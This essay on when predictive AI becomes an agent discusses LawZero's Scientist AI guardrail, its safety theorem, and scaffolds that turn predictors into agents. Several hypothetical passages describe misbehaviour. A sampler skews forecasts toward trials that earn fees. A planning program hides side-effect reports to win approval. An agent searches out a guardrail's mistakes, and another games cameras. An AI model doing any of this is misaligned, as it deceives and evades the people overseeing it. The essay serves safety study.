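For questions of safety, it is reasonable to count something as an action only if it affects the world, because a sum that stays in someone's head harms nobody. Philosophers also count some purely mental events as actions, such as adding up a bill in one's head, and drawing a sample could be one of them.

Internal samples affect the world almost entirely through the answer. Computation time can also reveal information, since a chemist who waits an hour might guess that her question was hard, but a program can prevent this by returning every answer after the same delay. A more serious problem is that samples can have a large effect through the answer alone. When the generator never proposed that the liver breaks down compound C, the forecast for the trial rose from 0.65 to 0.84. Although the system had deleted every sample, the higher forecast was enough for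 the chemist to go ahead.

The weakest premise is that the data determine the answer. As Bengio and colleagues say in their 2026 paper, the answer also depends on the prior and the class of models considered, and people choose both. A trained network also only approximates the posterior. Suppose the exact answer is 0.70, and two networks with the same training loss return 0.69 and 0.71. A chemist who requires at least 0.7 will cancel the trial if she has the first network and run it if she has the second, and the data do not determine which one she has. When a forecast influences what it predicts, the data determine even less, because several different numbers can be exactly right.

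A system isn't an agent just because it can make errors. A thermometer that reads one degree too high is wrong, but no goal is causing the error. A predictor's errors become more worrying if its training or the surrounding code pushes those errors towards a particular result.

### Acting through readers

The opposite view is that every system that answers questions acts, because its readers act on the answers. Armstrong and O'Rorke treated answering as an oracle's only action. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues partly conceded the point, writing that one may view even a question-answering oracle as an agent that affects its surroundings through its users' decisions. They said this would be worrying if the oracle had goals in the world. For example, an AI that maximized its long-run accuracy could gain by making the world more predictable.

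Taken literally, this view counts too many things as agents. A printed tide table determines when thousands of ships leave port, and nobody thinks the table is an agent. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) set a higher standard, by which an AI is agentic if it achieves goals robustly, despite chance and even opponents, rather than merely causing things. He treats agency as a matter of degree and says the laws of physics have none.

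Bengio measures the degree by how unlikely success would be if the moves were random. In the board game Go, perhaps one move in 100 is good enough against a reasonable opponent, and a player needs about 100 such moves to win. A random player would win with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. Describing a winning strategy therefore takes about 664 bits, since 2⁶⁶⁴ is roughly 10²⁰⁰.

However, the improbability of a result can't be the whole test. Ships that left at random times would almost never all leave at high tide, yet the tide table causes this every day. But the table doesn't depend on what the captains do, since it would list the same times if they all started sailing at low tide.

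### If the effects were different

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns this thought into a definition. An agent is a system that would change its policy, the rule connecting what it observes with what it does, if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit is one, because it would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

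In their worked example, a mouse is in the middle of three squares and can step left or right. There is a 90% chance that the cheese is on the right. The floor is icy, so a quarter of the time the mouse slips in the opposite direction. Stepping right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and stepping left gets it with probability 0.30. If the mouse slipped three times in four, the two probabilities would swap. A mouse that had learned this over many trials would start stepping left.

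A further experiment shows that the mouse adapts its position only to get the cheese. If its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, it would stop responding to changes in the ice.

Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on whether one includes the process that made it. If someone rewired a heater to cool the room, an existing thermostat would still switch it on in the cold, so the thermostat alone fails the test. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together pass. Kenton and colleagues say the same of a trained network whose weights no longer change. They conclude that simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that creates them.

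### Five cases

The table applies this test and two of LawZero's pillars of agency to five ways of using samples. It leaves out intelligence, which could be the same in every case, and counts training as part of the system.

| Case | Affordances | Goal | Would it adapt if its outputs had different effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral predictor averages its samples | Returns one number | None | No |
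| A system averages samples from a sampler trained on the effects of the final answer | Can shift one number through the choice of hypotheses | Whatever the training rewarded | Yes, through retraining |
| A newsletter publishes a forecast with no regard to its effects | Can influence every reader | None | No |
| A program picks text for its effects | Can show readers any sentence | The effects it picks for | Yes |
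| A scaffold carries out a simulated person's choices | Whatever the scaffold can do | The simulated person's | Yes, as a whole system |

Suppose a company earns a fee for each trial, and its developers reward the sampler whenever a forecast leads to one. Since the chemist requires a forecast of at least 0.7, the sampler learns to leave out the liver hypothesis, and the answer rises to 0.84. If the company's next client funded only trials with a forecast between 0.3 and 0.7, retraining would teach the sampler to include the liver hypothesis again, and the answer would return to 0.65. Training adapts the sampler to how the forecast affects the reader's decision, even though the system deletes every sample.

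Suppose the trade newsletter calculates a 0.3 chance of a shortage from stock records alone and prints it. Buyers react, and the chance rises to 0.48. The forecast reaches everyone and changes what happens, but the newsletter would print 0.3 whether its readers ignored it or panicked. In these two cases, the right test for agency is whether something selects the output for its effects, and judging by where the samples go gives the wrong answer.

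The same holds for text. A program that shows the chemist a randomly drawn sentence may lead her to buy compound C, but it would have shown her the same sentence even if she always ignored such advice. A program that drafts ten messages and sends the one most likely to make her buy the compound would send a different message if her habits changed.

Where the samples go does matter for the simulated person. When the predictor averaged over the night manager's possible plan to steal the stock, it took none of the plan's steps. Suppose a program instead repeatedly queries a model for the manager's next action and carries out the prediction. If the laboratory changes the lock, the model predicts that the manager would bribe a guard, and the program sends the guard an offer. The manager's predicted goal can now affect the world through the program, and the program and model together adapt as he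 would.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) imagine a model that makes each prediction as accurate as possible, without shaping early predictions to make later ones easier. Such a model would not try to take over the world's computers to improve its forecasts, unless it was predicting an agent that would. They add that one shouldn't trust a human who is doing their best to imitate a malign superintelligence, even though the human is not superintelligent.

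### Cases that are harder to classify

Kenton and colleagues show that a system can still be selected for its effects even if training never uses real effects. An earlier proposal would have rewarded a recommendation system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of for actual clicks. In practice, developers usually build such a model from records of how people responded to past recommendations. If people started responding differently, the user model would change and so would the recommendations, so the system would still be adapting to its influence on people. LawZero's rule covers this case because it forbids rewarding a predictor for predicted effects as well as real ones.

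Forecasts that account for their own influence are a harder case for the test for agency. The newsletter's self-consistent forecast is 0.75 when the chance of a shortage is 0.3 + 0.6p. If buyers became half as responsive, the chance would be 0.3 + 0.3p and the self-consistent forecast would fall to about 0.43. The forecast would change because its effects had changed, so a newsletter designed only to be accurate seems to pass the test.

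One reply is that the newsletter responds to buyers only because someone cares whether its forecasts match events. Its goal is therefore for the number and the outcome to match, with no preference about shortages. Kenton and colleagues similarly treat the part of a learning system that predicts rewards as an agent whose goal is accurate advice. Such a goal is harmless if the forecaster pursues it only by changing the number, but dangerous if the forecaster can also pursue it by changing the outcome, as a predictor trained on its published score would.

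The test also depends on which parts of the world the analyst chooses to describe. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that if the description leaves out a goal, one of that goal's causes can look like the goal. An analyst who left out the company's fees would conclude that the sampler simply favoured trials.

### Intentions as beliefs that come true

The philosopher J. David Velleman's account of intention suggests that choosing between self-consistent forecasts has something in common with a human decision. In *Epistemic Freedom* (1989), he considers someone deciding how to get home. If she concludes "I will walk home", she will walk, and if she concludes "I will take the bus", she will take the bus. Either belief would be true if she adopted it, so her evidence doesn't require her to believe one rather than the other. Velleman calls this epistemic freedom, and holds that an intention is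 a self-fulfilling belief of this kind.

The founder's AI is in a similar position when either 0.1 or 0.9 would prove accurate if announced. It has no such freedom when asked whether compound C blocks the receptor, because its answer doesn't affect the chemistry. Velleman's account therefore supports LawZero's worry about questions with several correct answers, where an AI that aims only to be accurate still faces the same kind of choice that a person settles by forming an intention.

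A well-known objection is that people can intend things they don't believe they will do. The philosopher Donald Davidson's 1978 example is a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies. He intends to make all ten but doubts that the last ones will be legible. A defender of Velleman can answer that the man believes he will press hard and intends the copies only in the sense that he hopes for them, though people don't ordinarily use "intend" that way.

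The opposite case matters more for predictors, because a belief can be self-fulfilling without being an intention. Someone who lies in bed convinced that she won't sleep may stay awake from worry, but she doesn't intend to. In his book *Practical Reflection*, also from 1989, Velleman counts a self-fulfilling belief as an intention only if a desire for it to come true motivates it. An AI that reports 0.1 only because an engineer started its calculation at 0.5 resembles the woman lying awake, while one that reports 0.9 because its code ranks success above failure is closer to the woman who decides to walk.

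### A guardrail that chooses by consequences

LawZero's guardrail deliberately makes release depend on consequences. Its designers first specify a harmful event H. Before releasing an answer q, the scaffold has the predictor estimate the probability of H in two situations, one in which it releases q and one in which it returns "no prediction". It then compares the two on the scale of log-odds, where

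logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

If c is everything the scaffold knows about the situation, the increase in risk is

Δ = logit Q(H | c, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)) − logit Q(H | c, do(Q̃(y | x) = no prediction))

The scaffold counts a negative Δ as zero and withholds the answer if Δ is at least a threshold α. The table gives examples with α = 1.

| Chance of harm if withheld | Chance of harm if released | Δ | Decision |
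|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 0.70 | Release |
| 1% | 3% | 1.12 | Withhold |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 1.10 | Withhold |
| 30% | 50% | 0.85 | Release |

An increase of 1 in the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The rule is therefore stricter about rare harms than likely ones. It blocks an answer that would raise a risk from 1% to 3%, but allows one that would raise a risk from 30% to 50%. This suits rare catastrophes better than everyday dangers, for which designers might also want to limit the absolute increase.

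The rule also treats silence as the safe option, and Bengio and colleagues note that cases where silence carries risks need a separate analysis. Refusing to answer can itself create a risk. Suppose a user asks whether certain steps will produce a toxin, and knows that the system refuses only when an answer would be dangerous. A refusal then suggests that the steps work. If refusing raises the chance of harm to 25%, and a full answer would raise it to 30%, then Δ is only 0.25 and the scaffold releases the answer. Refusing some harmless questions at random would make each refusal less informative.

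Small increases can also add up. If five releases each raise the log-odds of the same harm by 0.9, each passes, but together they can raise a 1% risk to about 48%. The designers therefore need a second limit, A_safe, for the whole period of use. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing A_safe among the releases but leave the details to future work.

A system with this guardrail meets Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent. If a cheap antidote made the toxin harmless and the predictor learned of it, the scaffold would release answers that it used to withhold. LawZero says in a footnote that a system "cares" about consequences, in a very minimal sense, if they influence its outputs. By that standard, the guarded system cares about H. Bengio and colleagues accept this and call the system intentionally sensitive to consequences, but they reply that the goal is written in the scaffold's code,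 not hidden in the predictor.

This is a narrow kind of agency, since the guardrail can only print or withhold the number for each question. But the arrangement relies on the predictor's estimates of harm. If the predictor put the risk after release at 2% when it was 3%, the scaffold would release an answer it should have withheld.

### The safety theorem

A predictor could cause serious harm by making many such errors that all help the same harmful plan. The safety theorem in the 2026 paper bounds the probability that training produces a predictor like this. It calls a predictor dangerous if using it with the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe, compared with a system that never answers anything. For any step t of training, the theorem states that

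P(the predictor at step t is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

To define the two factors, Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by training loss. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous networks in any band when the networks have random starting weights. C_bad is the most that training can multiply the dangerous fraction in any band. If R_shell is at most one in a billion and C_bad is at most a thousand, the probability of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

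The proof is short. Whatever band the trained predictor falls in, its chance of being dangerous is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over the bands can't be larger. Showing that the two factors are small is harder.

For R_shell, the paper's example is a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot, where H is severe harm to 100 initially healthy users. Causing this harm might require the guardrail to wrongly approve 100 messages to each user, or 10,000 in total. If one predictor in 100 would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction of predictors making all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio used Go to make the same argument in his talk.

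This calculation depends almost entirely on the errors being independent. One general flaw, such as a tendency to underrate harm that builds up slowly, could produce all 10,000 errors. If one network in 1,000 had that flaw, the dangerous fraction would be about one in 1,000 however many users there were. The paper says that the figure is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Its appendix adds that dangerous predictors can become much more common if harmful errors coincide with kinds of error that are common among predictors with the same loss.

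The theorem assumes that C_bad is finite, but the result is useful only if C_bad is small enough to keep the product well below 1. Consequence-invariance matters here because, without a reward for the effects of releases, training has no direct signal pointing towards dangerous predictors. Training could still favour them by accident if something it responds to, such as the size of the gradients, happened to correlate with danger. Bengio and colleagues propose testing whether such features predict danger among networks with the same loss.

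They also suggest searching narrow bands for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it. Networks with random weights almost never reach the low losses of trained ones, so drawing random networks won't reveal the dangerous fraction at those losses, where it matters most.

The theorem makes two further assumptions about the exact posterior. It measures danger by what the posterior predicts, so it doesn't count hazards that the data don't reveal. It also assumes that the guardrail is adequate when it uses the exact posterior, meaning that the total added risk stays within A_safe. Checking each answer separately doesn't guarantee this, as the five releases show. Readers who doubt that C_bad is small can rely on a simpler result in the appendix, which says that the final system is safe if training eventually reaches the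 posterior and the guardrail is adequate there. That result doesn't cover a predictor that someone deploys before training reaches the posterior.

The theorem concerns goals that arise inside a single predictor. It doesn't cover people who misuse an honest predictor, several predictors that interact, or agents that someone builds on top of a predictor.

### Programs that turn a predictor into an agent

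Building such an agent takes very little code. Suppose a drug company wants regulators to approve compound C this year. A program lists possible actions, gets the predictor's estimate of the chance of approval after each one, and carries out the action with the highest estimate. The predictor returns 0.40 for running a larger trial, 0.55 for excluding patients with liver disease, and 0.70 for hiding reports of side effects. The program will hide the reports, even if every estimate is accurate and the predictor has averaged and deleted all its samples.

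Kenton and colleagues analyse a common reinforcement learning design with the same structure, in which a critic predicts the reward each action would bring and an actor acts on those predictions. An analyst who modelled only the critic as an agent would conclude that the system isn't trying to influence its surroundings, because the critic is scored only on accuracy. But the actor and critic together do try to influence their surroundings. A neutral predictor can play the critic's role in any program that acts on the predictor's highest estimate.

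Accurate predictions don't make it safe to plan directly with a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a model that predicts what cameras will show, and a program that uses it to pick the action expected to lead to the most happy people on camera. The program might choose an action that makes people look happy to the cameras when they aren't. They therefore distinguish this use of a predictor from others that may be safer.

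In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could build an agent, even accidentally, by repeatedly asking the Scientist AI what an agent would do to reach some goal and having a program carry out the answers. They propose a second copy of the Scientist AI as a guardrail, which must be at least as capable as the agent it checks.

An agent that searches for plans is much more likely to find a guardrail's mistakes than a person asking single questions. If the guardrail approves one in 1,000 harmful plans and its errors are independent, an agent that tries 1,000 harmful plans has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Bengio said in answer to a question after his talk that designers will have to build agents that don't exploit the guardrail's mistakes, and that he has plans for this.

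The drug company's goal is at least written in code, so anyone who reads the program can see that it ranks actions only by the chance of approval, and can add a rule against hiding evidence. But the company decides who can read the program, and an honest predictor will answer its questions with or without that rule unless a guardrail withholds the answers.
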